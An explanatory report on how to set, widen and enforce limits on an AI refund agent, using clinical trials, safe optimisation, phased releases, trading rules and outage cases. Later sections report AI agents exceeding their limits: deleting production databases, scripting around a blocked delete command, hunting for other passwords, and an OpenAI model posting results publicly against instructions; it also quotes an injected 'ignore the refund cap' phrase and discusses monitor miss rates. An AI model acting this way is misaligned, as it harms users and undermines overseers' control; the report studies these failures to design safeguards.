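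Suppose six patients have received a dose. If one has a severe side effect (16.7%), the doctors give the next group a higher dose, and if two do (33.3%), they keep the same dose, as *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial* explains. If three do (50%), they lower it. Under BOIN, the doctors also drop a dose and every higher one for the rest of the trial if at least three patients have received it and the probability that its rate of severe side effects exceeds the target passes 95%. With four severe cases among six patients, that probability is about 97%, so they would drop the dose.

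After the last group, the statisticians smooth the results so that the estimated rate never falls as the dose rises. They then choose the dose whose rate is closest to the target.

BOIN relies mainly on results at the current dose, so it requires few assumptions about how toxicity grows with dose. Giving each refund band its own trial is similar in this way. BOIN also sets rules in advance for lowering the dose as well as raising it, while the loss-budget formula leaves such decisions to whoever recalculates it.

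But the shop could not copy the boundaries directly, because severe side effects are common in these trials and wrong refunds are rare. Under the formulas, a target of 0.3% wrong refunds means raising the cap when the observed rate is 0.235% or less and lowering it when the rate is above 0.357%. Three correct refunds in a row would therefore raise the cap, but an agent that gets 5% of refunds wrong has an 86% chance of getting three right. The shop would need groups of perhaps 1,000 refunds, and would raise the cap after two mistakes or fewer, keep it after three and lower it after four or more.

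Even then, BOIN allows more risk than the loss budget. After two mistakes in 1,000 refunds, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.63%, and the loss-budget formula gives a cap of only 79 euros. BOIN would raise the cap on the same results. It is designed to keep the failure rate near a target, which it sometimes exceeds, whereas the loss budget uses the bearable loss as a maximum. Aiming for a target makes sense when too low a dose gives a cancer patient no benefit, but a shop that keeps its cap too low loses only some staff time.

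Harm that appears late is a problem for BOIN too, because the next group has to wait until every patient in the current one has had a severe side effect or finished the observation period. A variant called TITE-BOIN allows decisions while some results are pending, but it pauses recruitment when results are pending for more than half of the patients at the current dose. The shop could likewise stop raising its cap while it is waiting for the bank's response on most of the recent large refunds.

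Ananthakrishnan and colleagues add that the highest tolerable dose isn't always the best one. With some newer cancer drugs, the benefit levels off while the side effects keep increasing, so researchers have extended BOIN to weigh both. The highest cap the shop can tolerate may also not be the best one. If few complaints involve more than 500 euros, raising the cap to 2,000 adds risk and saves clerks hardly any work.

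### Widening only where a safety bound holds

BOIN moves up and down a short list of doses, but engineers often have to choose among thousands of possible settings, for example when tuning the software that keeps a drone stable. SafeOpt, which Sui and co-authors introduced in 2015, looks for the best setting while trying never to test an unsafe one.

It starts from settings that people already know to be safe. After each experiment, a statistical model called a *Gaussian process* estimates the result at every setting, tested or not, and how uncertain each estimate is. This gives a lower confidence bound:

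lower bound = estimate − β × uncertainty

The number β (beta) controls the caution. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the original rule for adding a new setting x′ to the safe ones. There must be a setting x, already in the safe set, for which:

lower bound at x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ h

Here h is the lowest acceptable result, and L is the *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which the result can change from one setting to another. Suppose the shop requires at least 99% of refunds to be right, and the lower bound at a cap of 100 euros is 99.7%, which leaves a margin of 0.7 percentage points. If the share of correct refunds falls by at most 0.01 points per extra euro, the shop can raise the cap by up to 70 euros. If it falls by at most 0.002 points, the shop can raise the cap by up to 350 euros. The rule gives the maximum size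 of the next step, whereas operators who raise Turner's R must judge it themselves. But that maximum depends on L, which the shop can't work out from the results at 100 euros.

SafeOpt then considers the safe settings that might be the best and those whose results might show that other settings are also safe. From these, it tests the setting whose result is most uncertain.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tried a version of this on a real four-rotor drone. They needed only one controller setting that kept the drone stable, even if it flew badly, and a minimum acceptable score for its flying. To avoid choosing L, they simplified the rule to count a setting as safe whenever its own lower bound was above that score. They set β to 2. The algorithm improved the controller without human help, and they report no failures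 during the experiments.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one machine, and β = 2 was chosen for convenience, not calculated. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the theory behind SafeOpt requires a specific β, which depends on the noise in the measurements, the data so far and a bound on the function's norm, a measure of how sharply the results can vary across settings. As far as they know, every implementation had replaced this β with a rule of thumb such as 2, 3 or 4, and so had lost the theoretical guarantee.

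To test whether this matters, they generated 100 artificial functions, created 10,000 sets of noisy measurements from each and calculated the bounds with β = 2. On average, the bounds failed to contain the true function in 2,727 of every 10,000 cases, though the number varied widely between functions. Then they ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function. In 2,862 runs it tested at least one unsafe setting, which could have caused a crash on a real drone.

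Using the correct β requires knowing a bound on the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls this requirement a severe limitation, because engineers cannot currently derive such a bound from what they usually know about a machine. If they guess, according to *PACSBO* (2024), a bound that is too high makes the method overly cautious, and one that is too low can lead to unsafe experiments.

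Fiedler and colleagues propose a version that needs only L and a bound on the noise to be safe. They argue that L has a clear practical meaning, as the fastest rate of change, and that engineers are more likely to know it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that L and the noise bound are unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. It proposes estimating the norm from the data instead, with a proof of safety. But Fiedler and colleagues had already raised a difficulty with learning such constants along the way, which is that estimating L takes experiments that must themselves be safe.

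The dispute is about which unknown is easier to accept. For a drone it may well be L, the bound on how quickly behaviour can change, because physics sets such a bound, but nothing similar limits customers. If forged receipts appear only above a certain amount, any modest value of L is too low at that amount, and a shop that relied on one could raise its cap straight past it.

### A loss budget for a phased release

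Technology companies often rely on general guidelines to decide how fast to widen a release. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, developed an algorithm that chooses the size of each stage from the results so far. The company fixes a loss budget and a tolerance δ (delta), the highest acceptable chance of exceeding the budget over the whole release:

P(total loss stays within the budget) ≥ 1 − δ

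This addresses a weakness of the simple loss-budget formula, which limits only the average loss.

The loss is the difference between what happened to the people who got the new version and what would have happened to them under the old one. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so the algorithm estimates it from a randomly chosen comparison group that keeps the old version. If customers with the new refund cap cost the shop 9 euros each on average and those in the comparison group cost 7, the estimated loss is 2 euros per customer.

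The company also divides the tolerance among the stages. With ten stages and an overall tolerance of 5%, each stage can have about a 0.51% chance of exceeding the budget, because 0.9949 to the tenth power is about 0.95. At each stage, the algorithm picks the largest group that keeps this chance within the stage's share.

Suppose the shop has 4,000 euros of its budget left. It estimates an extra loss of 2 euros per customer, with a standard error of 1 euro, and the extra loss for individual customers varies with a standard deviation of 40 euros. Leaving out any uncertainty about what the shop has already lost, the largest group m satisfies:

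2m + 2.57 × √(m² × 1² + m × 40²) = 4,000

The 2.57 corresponds to a 0.51% chance under a bell curve. The solution is about 570 customers. If the shop had divided 4,000 by 2, it would have included 2,000 customers and had roughly an even chance of overspending.

The group never exceeds half of the people in a stage, because an even split gives the clearest comparison. If no group is small enough, the algorithm sets the size of the next one to zero. A company can also save part of the budget for later stages. In simulations of a feature that was harmful at first and then improved, saving some of the budget or tolerance eventually led to faster expansion, because there was still budget left when the feature became good.

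Li and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of a release with ten stages of 500 people each. The release exceeded its budget in about 1.2% of runs, compared with a tolerance of 5%, so the algorithm was more cautious than it had to be. The results were similar when outcomes were yes or no and when extreme values were more common than a bell curve predicts. Because the method planned each group from earlier results, it failed when the new version became more harmful at each stage. Harm from refunds could easily grow in this way as word spreads that the agent accepts poor receipts.

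They also compared their schedules with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn. For privacy reasons they had only group statistics, so they simulated the individual users. LinkedIn's analysts had set no explicit budget, but their schedule was close to the one the algorithm produced when it held back part of the budget at first. This suggests that the algorithm behaves sensibly, but not that it would have prevented more harm than the analysts did.

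The method also assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's results. Customers who share tips about the refund agent break this assumption and could raise losses in the comparison group as well as the new one.

### How the methods differ

The loss-budget formula takes a few minutes with a calculator. The other methods require more knowledge or more data, and they respond differently when results are bad.

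| Method | What people must know or choose | How fast the limit widens | What happens after bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment rule | Fraud over 90 days, with fixed thresholds | In jumps, from 100 to 250 to 500 euros | Under the draft rules, the provider lost the exemption after two bad quarters |
| BOIN | A target rate of harm and a list of doses | One dose at a time | The dose goes down, and very bad results rule it out |
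| SafeOpt | A safe starting point, a lowest acceptable result, and constants that are hard to know | As far as the lower bound allows | Safe settings stay on the list in the original version |
| Phased release | A budget, a tolerance and a comparison group | As far as the remaining budget allows, up to half of users | The next group shrinks, possibly to zero |

In the original version of SafeOpt, a setting that has once counted as safe never loses that status, because each new lower bound can only confirm or raise the previous one. If the bounds are wrong, as they often were in Fiedler and colleagues' tests, the algorithm can return to an unsafe setting even after a bad result. Berkenkamp and colleagues' simpler version recalculates the whole safe set after every experiment, so a bad result can remove a setting from it.

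The EU rule and BOIN limit the size of a single action or dose, while the phased release limits how many people receive it. The shop needs both kinds of limit. It could open each refund band to a limited number of customers, raise that number as its remaining budget allows, and move to the next band only after the current one has passed. It could also adopt a written rule for going back down, as BOIN does, such as closing a band if there is more than a 95% probability that its failure rate exceeds the target. SafeOpt seems the least suitable for refunds because it depends most on the failure rate changing smoothly with size.

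No published trial appears to compare these methods on AI agents, so the choice depends on how well their assumptions fit. For a shop with few large refunds, simple bands with separate counts are probably good enough, and staff can check the arithmetic themselves.

### Who chooses the tolerable harm

Each calculation starts with a number that people have to choose, because no trial can supply it. The shop chose 5,000 euros, the EU chose 0.13%, and doctors may choose 30%. Data can show what follows from such a number, such as how much fraud a threshold lets through, but not how much fraud is worth accepting for a quicker checkout.

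The new EU payments text directs the EBA to consider the safety of users' money, fair competition, convenient ways to pay, and the balance between fraud and the customer's experience, especially for small payments. People who agree on every fact about fraud can still weigh these aims differently.

The acceptable rate also depends on who bears the harm and what they might gain. A 30% chance of severe side effects may be reasonable for someone with cancer whom the drug might help, but not for someone taking a headache pill. In the shop, the owners can reasonably decide how much to risk on wrong refunds because they lose the money, but wrong refusals harm customers, who have no say in the budget. The shop could set a separate limit for wrong refusals, such as no more than 20 among 10,000 complaints a month. That is a rate of 0.2%, so staff would have to check 1,500 of the agent's decisions and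 find no wrong refusals. The manager probably shouldn't choose either limit alone, because their staff costs fall when the cap rises.

The numbers have to be fixed before the trial, as both BOIN and Li and colleagues' method require, because people who can adjust them after seeing the results can justify almost any limit. The limit is proportional to B, the bearable loss, so an impatient manager can double the limit by doubling B, without any new evidence about the agent. Lowering the confidence level also raises the limit. With 1,000 clean refunds, it is about 109 euros at 99% confidence and 167 euros at 95%.

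A company that hasn't explicitly chosen a budget and tolerance still accepts some risk. Li and colleagues suggest that it can work backwards from a past release to the budget and tolerance that the release implied. The shop could do the same. With a cap of 20 euros per refund, 10,000 refunds a month and a failure rate that could be as high as 0.3%, it has already accepted a possible loss of 600 euros a month.

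For some harms, no realistic trial can justify letting the agent act alone. Suppose one wrong action could cost a million euros, and the shop still has a monthly budget of 5,000 euros and takes 10,000 such actions a month. By the formula, it would need 50 years to collect the required six million clean actions. Even then, the calculation would show only that the average monthly loss was bearable, while a single failure could still bankrupt the shop. The owners have to leave such actions to a person, however good the agent's record is on smaller ones.

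## Enforcing the limit with caps, approvals, automatic stops and reversal

The shop's limit is only secure if the software that moves the money blocks refunds that exceed it. Writing the limit into the agent's instructions would make large refunds less likely, but the agent could still misread or ignore the instruction.

### Permissions instead of instructions

PocketOS had relied on instructions. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, writes that his project had explicit safety rules and that Cursor, the coding tool he was using, had its own. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the database, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands in Git, which tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. An agent's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the quoted rule shows how easily a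 written rule can leave a gap, because the agent had deleted the data through Railway's programming interface, not Git. Crane concludes that instructions are only advisory and that limits should be enforced through the programming interface and access tokens.

Railway's response partly supports him. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the hosting company offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. He admits that Railway hadn't made the right choice obvious. As he describes them, the tokens limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there, so a token meant for managing web domains in one project could presumably still delete that project's data.

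Removing access is also safer than blocking particular commands. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the course organiser Alexey Grigorev recalls reading about an agent whose user had blocked the usual command for deleting files. The agent wrote a short program that deleted them anyway. The story is second-hand, but a list of forbidden commands does have to cover every way of doing the damage, whereas an agent without access to the live data can't damage it with any command.

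The shop can keep the password for its payment account away from the agent. The agent sends each refund request to a separate refund service, an ordinary program that holds the password, checks the limits and makes the payment. The agent cannot change the service's settings. A customer might fool the agent by hiding the words "ignore the refund cap" in an email, but the service would still compare the refund amount with the cap because it does not read the email.

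### A request for 600 euros

Suppose the shop has raised its cap to 100 euros. A customer complains that a 600-euro washing machine arrived broken, and the agent decides to refund the full price.

The *cap per action* comes first. The refund service looks up the order, confirms that the customer paid 600 euros and has had no refund, and compares the amount with the cap. Because 600 euros is above the 100-euro cap, the service holds the request for a clerk and notifies the agent that it is on hold. A bare refusal might lead the agent to try something else, such as sending vouchers.

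The *cumulative budget* stops the agent from paying the 600 euros in six parts. If the limit per complaint is also 100 euros, the second payment goes to a clerk. The total must include pending payments. Otherwise, ten copies of the agent sharing one budget could check it at the same moment, each find 100 euros left, and pay out 1,000 euros in total. The service can prevent this by reserving the money before it pays.

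A *rate limit* restricts how many refunds the agent can make in a given time. A limit of 60 an hour leaves room for busy periods. If a fault made the agent pay out 20 euros every second, this limit would cut the loss from 72,000 euros an hour to 1,200. The limit should also apply to requests for approval, because a faulty agent could otherwise submit thousands of claims and make the one for the washing machine hard to find.

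The next control is *approval above the limit*. The clerk should see the order, the photographs and the customer's earlier refunds in the shop's own records, not just the agent's summary. The approval should cover one payment of 600 euros to one account and expire after a day. If the agent changes the amount or the account, it needs a new approval.

An *automatic stop* halts the agent's payments when a harm metric, a measured quantity that rises when actions go wrong, crosses a preset value. The shop could close a refund band after four wrong refunds in a sample of 1,000. Checking that many takes time, so the shop also needs a rougher measure that is available within minutes, such as the total paid in the last hour. After a stop, clerks handle every request until a person, not the agent, decides to restart the agent's payments. The customer with the washing machine waits longer but still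 gets an answer.

For *reversal*, the service could hold each large refund for 24 hours before sending the money, so that the clerk can still cancel it if the same photograph turns up in another complaint that afternoon. Once the money has left, the shop can only ask for it back. The delay is reasonable for a 600-euro refund but would annoy customers who are owed 20 euros.

Railway now uses a similar delay. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), the dashboard's 48-hour recovery period now also covers volumes deleted through the programming interface. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups. The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, so it suits a live database better than an archive that nobody opens for months.

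### Limits in automated trading

Financial markets have the most developed rules on limits for software that acts by itself. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. Its Article 8, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 8 Controlled deployment of algorithms* (2018), requires a firm to set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm. The US equivalent, rule 15c3-5 (2010), applies to brokers with direct access to the markets. Both rules closely match parts of the shop's system.

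| Part | EU Article 8 | US rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per action | Price and value of orders | Price and size of each order |
| Cumulative budget | The strategy's positions | Credit and capital thresholds, added up for each customer and for the broker |
| Rate limit | Number of orders | Price and size over a short period, and duplicate orders |

The EU rule also requires limits on the number of financial instruments an algorithm trades and the number of trading venues it uses. The European Commission said firms should set "cautious limits" and watch a new algorithm more closely than usual. A separate article of the regulation covers *kill functionality*, the means of stopping an algorithm in an emergency. Article 8 does not specify how high the limits should be or what evidence would justify raising them, so each firm has to decide.

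Knight Capital shows what can happen when a firm has a limit but doesn't enforce it. The broker, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute software failure on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes the failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

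In late July, Knight's technicians installed new code on the eight servers of its order router, a few at a time, but missed one. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop once it had completed a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter it relied on and never retested the function. When orders carrying the signal arrived on 1 August, the eighth server sent orders to the market without stopping. The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

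A cumulative limit would have helped Knight, but a cap on each order would not have, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. The trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which had grown by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic stop at the existing limit would have taken effect within about a second, and Knight would have lost about $140,000 if losses had been proportional to the position.

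Knight relied on people to notice problems instead. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Senior employees saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. An attempted reversal then made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused the old function to start up on those servers too.

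Knight had installed the code in stages, but the trading programme that needed it began only on 1 August, so Knight could learn very little from the earlier stages about how the code would behave in use. The US rule was already in force, and Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under it. The SEC believed that a check of the installation by a second technician could have prevented the event.

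### Changes that reach everything at once

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, which protect other organisations' computers and websites, released new software in stages but sent out changes to settings all at once. Their failures did not involve AI agents, but an agent with permission to change settings could cause the same kind of damage.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company sent a faulty update to Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. The update affected about 8.5 million devices, including some at hospitals and airlines, according to a Microsoft count cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

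CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this type of update had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied values for only 20. The tests and the first four live updates accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read it. When one of the updates on 19 July required a specific value there, the software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

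CrowdStrike cites the earlier successes as one reason it released the July update. By the formula behind the rule of three, four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. That figure also assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones, but the July update used a field that they had not.

Reversal was also slow. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers that had already crashed. Recovery took until 29 July to reach about 99% of its Windows installations. The company has since begun releasing these updates in stages, allowing time to collect results before each wider release. If the faulty update had first gone to 1% of the affected computers, and engineers had noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 devices would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

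Cloudflare had two similar failures the next year. *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's network had serious problems for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November 2025. On 5 December it failed for about 25 minutes, affecting 28% of the applications that relied on it. Each time, Cloudflare had sent a settings change to data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds. The November change was an automatic update to a machine-learning system that detects bots. Cloudflare's security systems then prevented its staff from reaching some of the tools they needed for the repair.

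The company's response, a plan called "Fail Small", had three aims:

- release changes to settings gradually, as it already did with software
- make each part of the network fail safely when another part breaks
- give staff emergency access to their tools

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the work is complete. Most internal settings changes now spread gradually, while software monitors the results and reverses changes that cause problems. If a server receives settings it cannot read, it keeps using the last ones that worked. Cloudflare's own assessment is that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic, though its reasoning is plausible. Gradual releases don't have to be slow, since Cloudflare started more than 50 for a single system in one week.

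If no earlier settings are available, Cloudflare has to either block traffic or let it through without the broken feature. For bot detection it lets traffic through, because an unfiltered website is better than an unavailable one. The shop should do the opposite for refunds and send every request to a clerk if the refund service cannot read the budget.

The shop's cap is itself a setting that takes effect everywhere at once. If a manager types 1,000 instead of 100, the wrong limit applies to every later refund. The shop could require a second person to confirm any increase and apply it first to a small share of customers. The shop doesn't need these precautions when lowering the cap, and they could delay an emergency reduction.

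### An approval that deleted a database

Human approval helps only if the approver understands what the action will do. Grigorev, for example, lost a database that held years of course data, according to Fortune (2026).

Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a tool that keeps a *state file* listing everything it has created. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site in a separate project, but he wanted to save money by sharing parts of the old one. He had also turned off the agent's permission requests. Because the state file was on his old laptop, Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began creating about a hundred components instead of the five or six he expected.

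Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the new components. While the agent was working, he copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked the file into the folder it was using. Terraform's list now included the live website. The agent then suggested that destroying everything on the list with a single command would be quicker than deleting components one by one. Grigorev agreed, not realising the list had changed.

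The command deleted the live database, and the automatic backups disappeared with it. Amazon, his hosting provider, had kept a hidden copy and took 24 hours to restore it. He doesn't blame the agent, because he approved the command.

An approval screen might have helped Grigorev if it had listed the live database among the items to delete, but not much if it showed only "run destroy?" He has since added safeguards that still work when the person approving makes a mistake. He turned on deletion protection, put the new site in its own Terraform project and set up a nightly backup that doesn't depend on the database.

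### Approval by another model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the coding agent's approval requests. Perhaps 93% of the requests deserved approval, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Judging how well they review requests would require knowing how many harmful actions they approved.

Anthropic's alternative, *auto mode*, replaces most of these requests with a second model, a *classifier* that decides whether an action may go ahead. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, pass without review. For everything else, a quick check blocks anything suspicious, and a slower check then reconsiders the blocked actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

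Anthropic drew its examples of what auto mode should block from its own incident records. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tried to delete copies on the shared server. In another, an agent that lacked access began searching for other passwords. In a third, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", and it picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

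The published error rates show the trade-off between the two checks:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 28%. The test actions came from Anthropic's own employees and may not represent what other users do.

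In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. This is a good reason for the shop to tie each approval to an exact amount and account.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer method. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, so it matters that a false alarm usually requires only one more attempt. Auto mode also has an automatic stop that uses the number of blocked actions as its harm metric. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask the user. If no user is available, the software ends the session.

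Anthropic considers auto mode much safer than running an agent with no checks, but possibly worse than careful approval of every action. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode when the stakes are high.

Cursor has a similar system. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The 4% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, because it includes actions that Cursor was right to block. The figures show that the system rarely disturbs users, but they don't show how well it protects them, because Gomes and McPeak give no rate for dangerous actions that get through.

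In testing, the classifier allowed some cases six times out of ten and blocked them the other four. The testers took this as a sign that its instructions were unclear. A cap in euros doesn't have this problem, since 600 is always more than 100. The shop could use a model to look for suspicious claims below the cap, but ordinary software should enforce the cap itself.

### Whether fewer requests get more attention

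Gomes and McPeak argue that people stop reading approval requests carefully after seeing enough of them, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. If so, asking a person to approve every action may provide little protection. The usual reply is that a well-set limit makes requests rare enough for people to take each one seriously.

Suppose 4,000 of the shop's 10,000 monthly refunds are for more than 20 euros and 500 are for more than 100. With a cap of 20 euros, one clerk working 20 days a month would have to decide 200 requests a day, with less than two and a half minutes for each. Raising the cap to 100 euros would reduce this to 25 requests a day, with about 19 minutes for each.

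The higher cap also means nobody checks refunds between 20 and 100 euros. Suppose that each month 15 of those refunds are wrong, averaging 50 euros, and 25 requests for refunds above 100 euros are wrong, averaging 400 euros. The monthly loss then depends on how many of those 25 the clerk catches.

| Cap | Requests a month | Wrong requests the clerk catches | Loss on refunds above 20 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
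| 20 euros | 4,000 | 50% | 5,375 euros |
| 100 euros | 500 | 50% | 5,750 euros |
| 100 euros | 500 | 90% | 1,750 euros |

If the clerk is no more careful with fewer requests, raising the cap costs the shop slightly more. But the higher cap is better if the clerk catches 54% of the wrong requests instead of 50%, which seems likely with eight times as long for each decision. Wrong requests would also make up 5% of the clerk's work instead of 1%, so the clerk would have more reason to expect them. On these figures the reply to the objection is convincing, although it depends on large refunds causing most of the loss.

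The clerk needs accurate information as well as time. Grigorev approved one command and misunderstood what it would delete, so fewer requests would not have helped him.

Neither Anthropic's 93% nor Cursor's 7% measures what share of harmful actions people catch, but the shop can measure this itself. Each month it could add 20 fake claims with forged receipts to the requests the clerk reviews, and cancel any approved ones before money moves. If the clerk catches only 10, the shop should assume that about half of wrong large refunds get through and set its loss budget accordingly.

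## How AI developers widen access in stages

The shop's refund service limits what one agent can do. The developer of the underlying model makes a broader decision about who may use the model and for what. Developers often start with a few employees or selected customers and widen access from there. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published accounts of several such cases, including some that went wrong.

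### GPT-2 and the dispute about caution

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. The company feared misuse, so it held back the full model and gave a few news outlets a limited demonstration, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. It later released a partial version, then the full model months afterwards. Many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown, and some critics suspected a publicity stunt.

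GPT-2 only wrote text, so the early stages limited how many people the model could reach, not what it could do. The last stage could not be undone, since anyone can copy a model once it is public.

In 2025 OpenAI published a post that presented its handling of GPT-2 as too cautious. The company said that at the time it had expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap, but that it now expected gradual progress. It favoured *iterative deployment*, which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them and improving the safeguards. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and accused the company of rewriting history. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step, sharing lessons each time, and that nobody had chosen this approach because they expected a sudden leap. He worried more about the burden of proof,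 because he thought the post implied that OpenAI should keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The absence of a disaster after GPT-2 doesn't show whether a staged release was necessary. The model may have been harmless, or it may have been risky and people had time to prepare. The disagreement is mostly about what to do before there is any evidence. The shop starts with a cap of 20 euros because it has no record of larger refunds, not because anyone has shown that they are dangerous. If it needed proof of danger before limiting refunds, as Brundage feared would be required of AI developers, it would start at 2,000 euros and lower the cap after losing money.

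### An unreleased model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited, monitored internal trial of a model that could work on a task by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model posted them there.

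In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. The shop has the same problem when an agent refunds a 1,000-euro sofa in fifty payments of 20 euros.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. It paused access and made several changes:

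- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because its models had been getting worse at this as the work went on.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

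OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had not seen the model get round the safeguards in any serious way.

While access was still limited, the small trial exposed failures that the tests had missed, but it did not keep all the effects small. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The post contained a useful training technique, so it probably hurt nobody. If it had contained customers' data, closing it quickly would not have been enough to prevent harm.

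Limiting the number of users doesn't limit the number of people affected. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares such incidents to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board.

OpenAI also produced the evidence that the repairs worked. It ran the trial, wrote the new tests and judged how severe the remaining failures were. Its account doesn't give the number of sessions since access returned, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The replays are limited evidence too, because they covered only situations OpenAI already knew about and, according to OpenAI, the model doesn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in a replay.

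One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but it timed out before it ran. The damage might have been minor even if it had run, but a severity rating should depend on what the command could have done, not on whether it happened to time out.

### Capability thresholds and limits on actions

OpenAI decides how carefully to handle a model largely by what the model can do. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two *capability thresholds*, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards before deployment. One that reaches Critical could create new routes to such harm and also needs safeguards during development.

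OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Such policies are now common among large developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines twelve policies that companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

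A capability threshold applies to a whole model, while the shop's cap applies to one action. A model doesn't need exceptional ability to delete a company's database with one command, as happened at PocketOS, and a model above the Critical threshold may spend most of its time on harmless office work. The shop therefore can't infer a safe refund cap from the developer's threshold. The developer also couldn't replace its threshold with a cap on payments, because someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack may never ask it to pay for anything.

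Testing a capability and setting a cap also need different evidence. Experts testing a capability look for the most the model can do, and one working attack may be enough to show that it has a dangerous skill. To set a cap, the shop needs to know how often the agent fails in ordinary use, which takes many cases.

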